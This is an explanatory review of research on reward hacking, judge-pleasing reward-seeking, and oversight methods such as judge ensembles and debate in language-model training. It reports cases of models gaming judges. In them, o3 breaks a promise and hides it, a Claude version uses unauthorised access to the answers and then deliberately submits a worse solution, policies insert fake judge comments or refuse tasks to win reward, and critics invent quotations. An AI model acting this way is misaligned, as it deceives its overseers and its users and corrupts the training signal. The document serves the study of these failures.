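Chance matters less when the policy already makes the mistake that the judge accepts. Of the suspect programs that Zhang examined, 47% were wrong in one run and 46% in another run of the same model. Across three model families, the share ranged from 45% to 63%. The policies already made these errors, so the share depended mostly on the model and hardly at all on the run.

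### Protection or delay?

Training reliably finds some of a judge's errors. It is likely to find an error when the policy already writes the text that triggers it in about one in a thousand answers or more, especially if that trigger works on many different questions and tends to occur in good answers. Partial credit makes discovery more likely by giving the policy a path to the trigger, and hard questions do so by leaving it few other ways to earn reward. Without these conditions, a run of ordinary length often misses the error, as two of Wang and colleagues' eight runs did.

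If a policy missed a judge's error just because the trigger was rare, the protection lasts only while the number of answers stays small. Suppose developers know the trigger, search all 128,000 answers from a run and don't find it once. They can be 95% confident that its rate was below about one in 43,000, but a trigger just below that rate would appear more than 200 times in a run of ten million answers.

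If the policy can't produce the trigger, longer training may not change that. Clay and colleagues' Qwen3-8B stayed at zero under both kinds of reward, but it learned the film line perfectly after supervised training had raised its starting rate. The protection came from the model's starting point, which developers change whenever they switch to a more capable model or add new training data.

A policy may also have encountered the trigger but gained little from it, because its correct answers already earned nearly full marks. This comes closest to real protection, because more training makes the policy better at the task and leaves even less to gain. The protection ends when the questions get harder. Deng and colleagues' easy-first runs may be an example, since the policies reached onset early despite starting with easy questions.

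A policy that stops trying to exploit a judge's error early in training may still exploit it later. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which policies tried to exploit a weakness, failed, went back to ordinary answers and later succeeded. This happened most readily when honest work earned little reward. The policies would have looked safe if they had been tested while they were giving ordinary answers.

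Developers can lengthen the delay on purpose. Deng and colleagues used a simulator, fitted to small runs, to choose problem orders that should postpone exploitation. In real runs with these orders, exploitation began 96.6% later on average, and the policies wrote slightly more correct programs before it did. In another set-up, with less than half the usual learning rate, the runs apparently ended before exploitation took hold. These methods delayed exploitation without fixing the checker's weakness.

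These results don't settle Google DeepMind's broader hypothesis that strong optimization finds flaws in any fixed judge. The runs that missed an error used small models and at most a few hundred thousand answers each, and no one has continued them long enough to see whether the policies would eventually find it.

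## Can a policy learn to please the judge instead of doing the task?

In the runs described so far, the policy found a judge's errors one at a time during training, and it missed some because it rarely wrote the text that triggered them. A policy that had learned to please its judge wouldn't have to trigger each error by chance first. If it learned from any source that its judge likes clinical vocabulary, it could use that vocabulary in its next answer without ever having been rewarded for it.

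Researchers often call pleasing the judge instead of doing the task *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its judge and acts on its beliefs about what the judge rewards. A belief here is a claim that the model can recall and that affects its behaviour.

The definition covers a policy that treats approval as its goal and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further changes to its weights. These two policies act alike as long as the judge is present. The definition excludes habits that the judge happens to reward. A model may also seek reward in some settings and not others, perhaps on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat.

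### When pleasing the judge pays

Suppose two policies are equally good at a task. One always gives the answer its designers want. The other gives whatever answer it predicts the judge will pass. The judge and the designers disagree on a share $e$ of the questions, and the judge-pleasing policy predicts the judge correctly on a share $m$ of those. On the remaining questions, it misreads the judge a share $u$ of the time and loses a pass it would otherwise have earned. Its lead in average score is then

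$$e\,m-(1-e)\,u$$

If the judge errs on 5% of questions and the policy predicts 60% of those errors, the policy gains 3 points. If it also misreads the judge on 2% of the other questions, it loses 1.9 points, for a net gain of 1.1. If it misreads the judge on 4% of them, it loses 3.8 points, for a net loss of 0.8.

A policy that tries to please the judge can fit the judge's scores better than one that tries to do the task, but only if it predicts the judge well on ordinary questions. A policy that tries to do the task can answer those questions without predicting the judge at all. A small model with only a vague idea of how its answers are scored would probably do better by just attempting the task.

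Large models have less trouble discovering that they can please the judge, because they have read about unit tests, grading rubrics and reward models in pretraining. Højmark and colleagues expect that the more a model knows about its own situation, the more readily it will discover this strategy, even without more reinforcement learning. The instrumental policy in the share-trading thought experiment had a similar advantage, because its work already required it to predict people.

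If the judge makes no errors and the policy never misreads it, the lead is zero and nothing in the scores favours either policy.

Judge-pleasing may be hard to train away. The standard remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong goal is to vary its training. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, and further training can then correct it. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work on a judge-pleasing policy, because a policy that predicts the judge correctly will earn full reward however its training is varied.

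### Why varied training might favour it

Varied training could even make judge-pleasing more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that spreading the same amount of computing over more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including judge-pleasing.

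The natural-selection equation used earlier shows why. Let $x$ be the share of answers with some trait, and let $d$ be how much more those answers score on average than the others. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,d \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=d$$

The logarithm of the trait's odds rises at the steady rate $d$ for as long as the trait earns that advantage.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 starts with reasoning about what the judge wants, which adds 0.1 to the score on every kind of task. Each kind of task also has its own trick, which appears in one answer in 100 and adds 0.5. Training lasts 100 units of time. If there are only two kinds of task, each gets 50 units, and its trick reaches half of its answers after about 9. Reasoning about the judge would take 92 of the 100 units to become that common.

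Now suppose there are 100 kinds of task, so each gets one unit of training. The share of answers using each trick rises only from 1% to 1.6% on its own kind of task. Reasoning about the judge gains from every unit, so it ends up in 69% of answers.

The example assumes that what the policy learns on one kind of task carries over fully to the rest. It also leaves out the factor that slows the growth of rare traits in real training. *Physics of RL*, a post, finds in its own toy model that more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reasoning about reward. On a log-log plot of the two quantities, the boundary between runs where such reasoning takes over and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

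Pleasing the judge works on every kind of task, but so does trying to do the task well. Training on varied tasks discourages narrow tricks, but that is no reason to expect it to favour pleasing the judge over doing the task. Which one the policy learns still depends on how often the judges err and how well the policy predicts those errors. Variety may affect this too, because different kinds of task tend to have different judges with different weaknesses, so a habit that exploits one judge fails with the next. A policy that models each judge can still exploit them all.

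### Signs in existing models

Some models write about their judges while they work. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the judge rewarded even numbers. The model followed the judge instead of the user. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two training versions of o3 reasoned about the judge in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the judge in 39% to 42%.

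Højmark and colleagues also collect cases from other companies. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a judge would check and adjusted their answers to match. A version of Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on its beliefs about a judge without writing them down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does. Anthropic found that in about 5% of a sample of Opus 4.8's training episodes, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was tracking a judge that neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned. Anthropic also found that such unwritten reasoning grew over training in Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing the model's internal representation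 of the judge changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. So the model was using the representation to earn reward. This doesn't by itself mean it was pleasing the judge instead of doing the task, because a policy that is trying to do the task also benefits from knowing how the judge will check its work.

To find out whether a model is pleasing its judge, researchers need to know what it would have done if it had believed something else about the judge. They can't just state a new belief in the prompt, because capable models often treat such a statement as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, one model chose what users preferred, reasoning that judges would reward it.

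### Teaching a model what its judge likes

Researchers can instead change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 for a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. One was that they rate recipes more highly when the ingredients include chocolate, however unsuitable. Anthropic says the researchers then trained the model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so.

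The researchers kept some of the claims out of this second stage, including the claim that reward models prefer answers in Spanish that contain a colour word. A model that had learned only a set of separate tricks would have had no reason to add colour words to its Spanish. According to Højmark and colleagues, models taught in this way went on to behave as the documents implied. *Diff Mining*, which compares the words a model favours before and after extra training, also found a trace of the colour claim. On Spanish or multilingual text, the words that stood out included colours.

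This is good evidence that a model can use its beliefs about what judges like to decide what to write, without being rewarded for each case. But the researchers supplied those beliefs and trained the model to act on them, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to measure whether ordinary training had taught a model to please the judge. They chose matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They then trained one copy of a model on about 9,000 documents saying that the judge prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double, and taught a second copy the reverse. The documents included style guides, training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. They described only what people or judges prefer, so neither copy had an example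 of another model's behaviour to imitate.

If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and $R_2$ is how often the second copy does, the measure is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model follows the judge more than the users. The logarithms allow fair comparisons when a model already uses one style nearly all the time and has little room to change.

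The documents have to include both the judge's preference and the users'. In early trials, a model taught only one party's preference drew conclusions about the others. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned only what the judge liked might assume that users liked it too.

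To check the method, the researchers trained copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the judge, the users or the leadership, and tested whether $\Delta$ could tell them apart. It did so on short programming tasks. For example, the judge-pleasing copy used one style 81 percentage points more often when the judge preferred it than when the users did. Results for the copy trained to please users were less clear, and it leaned slightly towards the judge on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that copy, and note that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the judge before this training. The size of $\Delta$ for a single model is therefore hard to interpret, and changes in $\Delta$ between versions of the same model are better evidence.

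### Did o3 become more judge-pleasing during training?

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. For each version, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies on different combinations of preferences and parties, then gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

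Later versions followed the judge more, whether the documents put the judge in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents put two of the other parties in conflict, the results changed less between versions. The increase in following the judge was clear on short programming tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that came with a moral dilemma.

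The promise test also allowed an experiment on honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then faces a coding task that it can complete only with that tool. This time the documents described a judge that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the judge rewards finishing | Taught that the judge rewards honesty | Difference |
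|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logarithmic scale, the difference grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it had apparently been acting all along as if the judge rewarded finishing. Only the documents about a judge that rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

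In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its judge would run the tests and fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, but it matches the pattern in the rates.

The increase could have other causes. A later version might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. Better recall alone wouldn't create a preference for the judge, but it could increase an existing one. Højmark and colleagues tested several such explanations and concluded that none was enough to explain the increase. They also found that the models often failed to recall the documents in some settings, which would hide any judge-pleasing there.

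### A failed replication

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), a participant in ARENA, a course for people entering alignment research, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of this model from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). The participant, who writes as vigji, reports that the effect did not appear.

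This is a useful check because anyone can inspect Olmo's training, whereas outside researchers can't repeat the o3 experiment. But it doesn't refute the o3 result. Olmo may have had less reinforcement learning, or may have less information about how its developers train it, and either would make it harder to learn to please the judge. Nobody has distinguished between these explanations.

Højmark and colleagues' other results also suggest that reinforcement learning produces very different amounts of judge-pleasing in different models. In a choice between two ways of writing a list in code, gpt-oss-120b's rate shifted by an average of 33 points towards the one it had learned the judge preferred, while the rate for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, shifted by 2 points. The o3 results are direct evidence that judge-pleasing can grow during a company's own training run, and the growth of unwritten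 reasoning about judges in Claude Fable 5 also suggests this.

### When rewarded cheating spreads

A policy that exploits one error may have learned nothing more general. It might, for example, just have a habit of marking difficult software tests as "skip" so that they don't count against it. Højmark and colleagues looked for something more general in versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. As before, they taught these models the invented style preferences.

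The average shift towards the judge's preferred way of writing a list rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Choosing between harmless styles isn't cheating, so the training affected more than the cheating it rewarded. The effect on Kimi was small, perhaps because Kimi learned mostly habits or because its idea of a judge doesn't match the one in the documents.

The spread can also go beyond code style. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 experiments, by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by another group, in which rewarding open cheating made models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the models coming to treat the judge's approval as a separate target from doing the task. A policy that learned that reward matters more than what the designers want could apply that lesson almost anywhere, while one that learned only to skip tests would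 not be expected to misbehave elsewhere.

By this reasoning, the harm comes partly from the conflict between what the designers want and what the judge rewards. *Inoculation prompting* reduces that conflict by changing the training instructions. For example, the prompt might tell a medical policy that the judge will pass any answer written in clinical vocabulary, and that the policy may exploit this. A policy that does so is following instructions, so the reward no longer teaches it to go against its designers. Developers remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

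Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy and cite work from 2026 in which models trained this way still generalised badly. The instruction doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so the policy still gets practice at exploiting them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such instructions can make aligned motives fit the training nearly as well as reward-seeking does. It also argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that fit. For example, a policy might care about getting high reward on its current task, or it might want to be the version its developers release. Both would please the judge in training, but the second policy would have reasons to behave well for much longer and to influence its developers' decisions.

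If flawed judges are going to produce some bad motive anyway, developers could try to choose which one. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Redwood Research tentatively proposes giving models a harmless kind of reward-seeking that would act like a spillway, which carries excess water safely past a dam. The hope is that any pressure to cheat would strengthen this motive instead of a dangerous one, such as a desire for long-term power. The proposal depends on developers being able to choose a model's motives, which the o3 results suggest they don't yet do reliably.

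### Judge errors are not the only cause

Training can make a model cheat more even when the judge makes no mistakes. Azarbal and colleagues showed this in 2025 by having a model write answers under instructions that encouraged cheating. They discarded every answer that cheated and trained the model on the rest, with the instructions removed. The model then cheated more than it had before, probably because the remaining answers still carried traces of the instructions, such as attention to how the tests worked.

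This was supervised training on selected answers, but reinforcement learning can also spread traits that the judge doesn't reward, an effect called trait hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues showed that in a simple policy, a trait the reward ignored became more common when it tended to occur in better answers and rarer when it tended to occur in worse ones.

Reasoning about the judge could be such a trait. Suppose a policy begins 10% of its medical answers by considering what the judge will check. This makes it more careful, so it gets 60% of those answers right, compared with 50% of the others. A judge that makes no errors will then reinforce reasoning about the judge, because it leads to more correct answers. The habit does no harm while the judge is accurate, but it would matter if the developers later used the same policy with a weaker judge, since the policy would already be looking for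 what the judge checks.

So fixing a judge's errors removes the extra reward for judge-pleasing, but may not prevent a policy from learning it.

Good behaviour can also spread to situations that training did not cover. In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and openness to correction in realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. They then tested the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and helpful behaviour. The models did better on most of these than models given the same amount of other training, which is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning teaches only narrow tricks or the pursuit of reward.

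But a judge-pleasing model could also do well on such benchmarks. If it has learned that judges reward honesty, and it treats a benchmark as another judge, it will answer honestly. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward. They cite early evidence from their previous work, in which training meant to prevent deception carried over less well when the model was more aware of its judges.

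The late version of o3 broke its promise 9% of the time when it had learned that the judge rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that figure would have thought the model fairly trustworthy.

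## Do independent checks keep a policy from learning the judge's errors?

Pessimists think policies learn the wrong thing because the judge's errors are systematic. If they are right, catching those errors during training, or making them less systematic, should help the policy learn the intended concept, so each remedy for a flawed judge also tests their explanation. Most remedies add a check, such as a second judge or a critic that argues against the policy's answers. The check can help only where its mistakes differ from the judge's.

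### Averaging several judges

Suppose each judge's error on an answer has two parts, an error $c$ that all the judges share and an error $u$ of its own. As the earlier formula for correlated errors implies, averaging $J$ judges reduces only the second part. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the remaining error and the disagreement to expect among the judges:

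$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

If each judge's own errors have a variance of 1 and the shared errors have a variance of 0.25, a single judge's total error variance is 1.25. Averaging five judges reduces it to 0.45, and averaging fifty to 0.27.

Training makes the remaining error matter more because it pushes the policy toward answers that score well. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped with variance $v$, the highest score among $K$ answers exceeds that answer's true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. With 100 answers, this limit is 3.4 for one judge, 2.0 for five and 1.6 for fifty.

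Disagreement depends only on $u$, so it can't reveal the errors that judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting shared errors requires outside information about quality or further assumptions. Li and Cai found much the same for supervisors that label training data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google found this limit early. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), they pretrained five language models from different random starting points, fitted several reward models from each, and used them to pick the best of many summaries. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretrained models raised it to 90%.

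But averaging the reward models didn't remove the habits that all of them encouraged. Policies trained for helpfulness came to write about half their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human ratings. Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy left out numbers.

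Panels of language models have the same weakness. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy on school mathematics using the average score from four models of different families as the reward. This reward was steadier than a single judge's, but with long training the policy learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

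Averaging judges' scores can even work worse than using the better judge alone. A Berkeley paper, *Judging the Judges* (not the study of padded answers with the same title described earlier), trained a small Qwen model on medical questions. Policies trained with one judge each scored 0.296 and 0.338 on a medical test, and a policy trained on the average of both judges scored 0.307. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the averaged policy's score to 0.347. Also weighting judges by their confidence, with a different pair, gave 0.364, but one of those judges also graded the test. On science questions with known answers, the gain over the best single judge was only 0.6 percentage points. Dropping disputed answers removes some errors that only one judge makes, but by Afrin and Shihab's argument it can't remove errors the judges share.

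Biases that point in opposite directions do cancel. In *CoEval* (2026), one judge's scores fell as answers got longer (correlation −0.18) and another's rose (0.23), but the panel's average score had almost no correlation with length. The test used existing answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained against the panel, but it suggests that a useful panel needs judges with opposing biases. Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to achieve this, since Kohli found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

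### A blind spot that five judges share

The cleanest experiment on shared errors concerns capital cities. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know".

They first made a judge with scattered errors, which passed an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the policy was trained, the judge passed 83–85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, about what chance would give. The policy had memorised the errors one question at a time and learned nothing general from them, as the optimists would predict.

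Real judges produced a different result. Of 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a country that no longer exists, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama policy answered 12 of these correctly, but a strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. When tested on new questions after training, the policy refused to name 98% of the former countries' capitals it had known. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

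To check that those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient judge and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. When the judge accepted all twelve, the policy refused 5% of questions about former capitals, and when it rejected all twelve, the policy refused 90%. The policy also distinguished former states from present-day ones more sharply than its judges did. One judge rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, and the policy trained on it refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

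In the arithmetic experiments, policies avoided a judge's false negatives by answering differently. Here the question itself triggers the false negatives, so a policy can avoid them only by not answering. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges made the same errors. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals.

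A check that used no judge worked better. Yue and Vance had each untrained model answer every training question many times, then rewarded the policy for giving its model's most common answer, or for abstaining where the answers disagreed. These policies did about as well on new questions as policies trained with the answer key, and kept nine in ten of the former capitals. The method worked because the models already knew the capitals. Training with the answer key corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, so individual correct verdicts carried over as little as individual mistakes did.

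### Judges that reason

A stronger judge should make fewer errors of every kind. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no answer key. They treated scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as correct, trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate them, trained policies against those judges, and then scored the policies with gpt-oss-120b.

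When judges gave a score straight away, the policies trained against them earned nearly full marks from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric for each request improved its agreement with gpt-oss-120b but didn't prevent the fall either.

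A Llama policy trained against a judge that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse requests, even as policies trained this way earned rising scores from gpt-oss-120b. The scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which made such judges seem to solve the problem until the researchers read the answers. Asked for an essay on good habits, the Llama policy claimed that writing essays was against the rules, inserted a line marking the end of its answer, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected followed this pattern.

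gpt-oss-120b kept falling for the trick even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, fell for it too. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, the eight-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Policies that started from two Qwen models didn't do as well there, so the trick doesn't always carry over.

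*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that the exploits that policies learned against two judges partly fooled a Llama judge from another family, while those learned against a third hardly fooled it.

These results also limit what researchers can learn by using a panel of stronger models to measure true quality. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel exposed the judge's errors because the panel's scores levelled off while the judge's kept rising. If the panel's scores had kept rising too, the policy might have been improving, or it might have been exploiting errors that the judge and the panel shared.

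### Removing one known bias

Developers often know one of a judge's biases and correct for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what a policy does next. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(y) = r_{\text{model}}(y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They ran four training runs at each of three penalties, including zero.

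| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the policies also became more confident and less accurate, which did not happen in the runs without a penalty. The researchers call this *reward bias substitution* and explain it as pressure moving from one bias to another. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and hedging takes up words, so a policy that has to be brief gives up its hedges first. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a standard multiple-choice test would have concluded that the correction had worked.

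Testing a corrected judge on a fixed set of answers can't show how the correction will affect training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four corrections can look identical on such a set, even to testers who know every answer's true reward, and still produce different results in training. One may remove the bias without side effects, another may improve answers while strengthening a different bias, a third may replace one bias with another, and a fourth may remove something useful. The result depends on which answers the starting policy tends to write. To tell these cases apart, developers have to train a policy against the corrected judge, or use the judge to select answers, and then measure other features of the resulting answers. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved to another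 feature.

So the pessimists are right that once developers remove one of the judge's errors, the policy learns another. But their argument also implies that accuracy should recover as fewer known biases remain, and this experiment removed only one.

### Training a critic against the policy

Unlike a fixed correction, an opponent can respond when the policy changes tactics. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a judge, and training rewards each for winning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested a simple version on difficult competition mathematics. The policy writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If the policy wins a share $r$ of the votes, its reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. The same model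 is trained in both roles, while the judge stays fixed. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement.

They tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In the notation used earlier for random errors, with $p$ the share of bad answers and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the judge's pass-or-fail scores,

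$$\text{MCC} = \frac{J}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For a given share of bad answers, a falling MCC therefore means that training pushes less strongly towards good ones.

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

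With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. A policy trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The gain is only two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. That matters more in practice, because developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training. This supports the pessimists' account of the cause, since exposing the judge's errors during training restored part of what they had cost.

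Debate could also make up for a worse judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its replies to under fifty words, the policy exploited the judge faster. Letting the policy answer the critic before the verdict restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the normal judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in every set-up they tried, a policy trained directly on the judge learned to exploit it. They hypothesise that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They tested only one task and one pair of models, which isn't enough to establish this.

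By the same hypothesis, the critic should exploit the judge too, and it did. The judge favoured length, so in early runs the critic's arguments grew longer until it won almost every time and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, even though some real mistakes take longer to explain. The critic then turned to bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations. This looks much like bias substitution.

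The tricks a critic learns may do less harm than those a policy learns. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* found, in a separate experiment on easier mathematics, that accuracy rose even as the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to attack every solution. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the policy could no longer reply. Rejections of correct answers (false negatives) also did less damage than false positives in the arithmetic experiments. If the critic attacks everything, correct solutions may still win slightly more often than wrong ones, and that difference may be enough because the algorithm only compares answers with one another.

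Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that a critic that didn't train alongside the policy did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* found almost no benefit from optimizing the critic. Instead of training models, its researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, with 50 critiques of each solution, and selected the ones that did best with the judge. On coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic reversed that. The two findings are compatible if a learning critic matters only after the policy has learned to beat a fixed one, a point that selecting among 50 samples may never reach.

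The judge also has to be able to use what the critic says. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), advises developers to check that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and that the judge verifies the critic's claims rather than trusting them. In the DeepMind experiments, a critic trained with the true answers quickly learned to spot wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge. If the policy, the critic and the judge all wrongly treat a single dose of ibuprofen as safe with warfarin, the critic won't object to that error. This is less of a problem in mathematics than it would be in medicine, because a critic can often show a mathematical mistake step by step.

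### Planning for unknown human errors

Debate ultimately depends on judgments that people make or that a model copies from them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) sets out a protocol for the case where some of those judgments are systematically wrong and nobody knows which.

In the theory behind debate, a long procedure could settle a hard question by breaking it into many small ones and asking a person each of them. Debate avoids most of that work by having people answer only the questions that decide the argument. Asking the same question repeatedly corrects for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so the post assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$.

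The critic can also choose a rule that flags at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$. Whenever the debate reaches a flagged question, the critic may replace the person's answer with any answer. Since the critic could flag exactly the questions that people get wrong, an argument that survives every possible choice also survives the real errors.

For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 1%, and suppose the policy argues that a treatment plan is unsafe. One argument rests on judgments about bleeding, which make up 0.8% of questions, and another on judgments about kidney function, which make up 0.7%. The critic can't flag both kinds because together they exceed 1%, so the policy wins if either argument is enough by itself. If the policy had only the argument about bleeding, the critic would overturn it, even if people are always right about bleeding. The protocol rejects some true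 conclusions to avoid accepting ones that depend on a single kind of judgment.

How much it gives up is unclear. A commenter on the post describes a debate about whether a computer program will ever stop running. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so the critic could flag them all.

Choosing $\mu$ is a harder problem. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a trained debater could steer towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%. A judge's average error can differ from its largest error in the same way. Developers can observe which questions debates raise, so they could measure errors on those instead, but they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about strange questions.

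The flagging rule would also be far too large to write down. The post suggests keeping a frozen copy of the critic from the start of the debate and querying it afresh each time to decide whether to flag a question. Developers could check on a random sample that it doesn't flag too many, but the copy would have to predict most of the debate. To set $\varepsilon$, the post's discussion suggests having experts with more resources recheck some answers. It also suggests raising $\varepsilon$ until debates stop producing useful results and then lowering it slightly, but this bases the choice on usefulness rather than safety.

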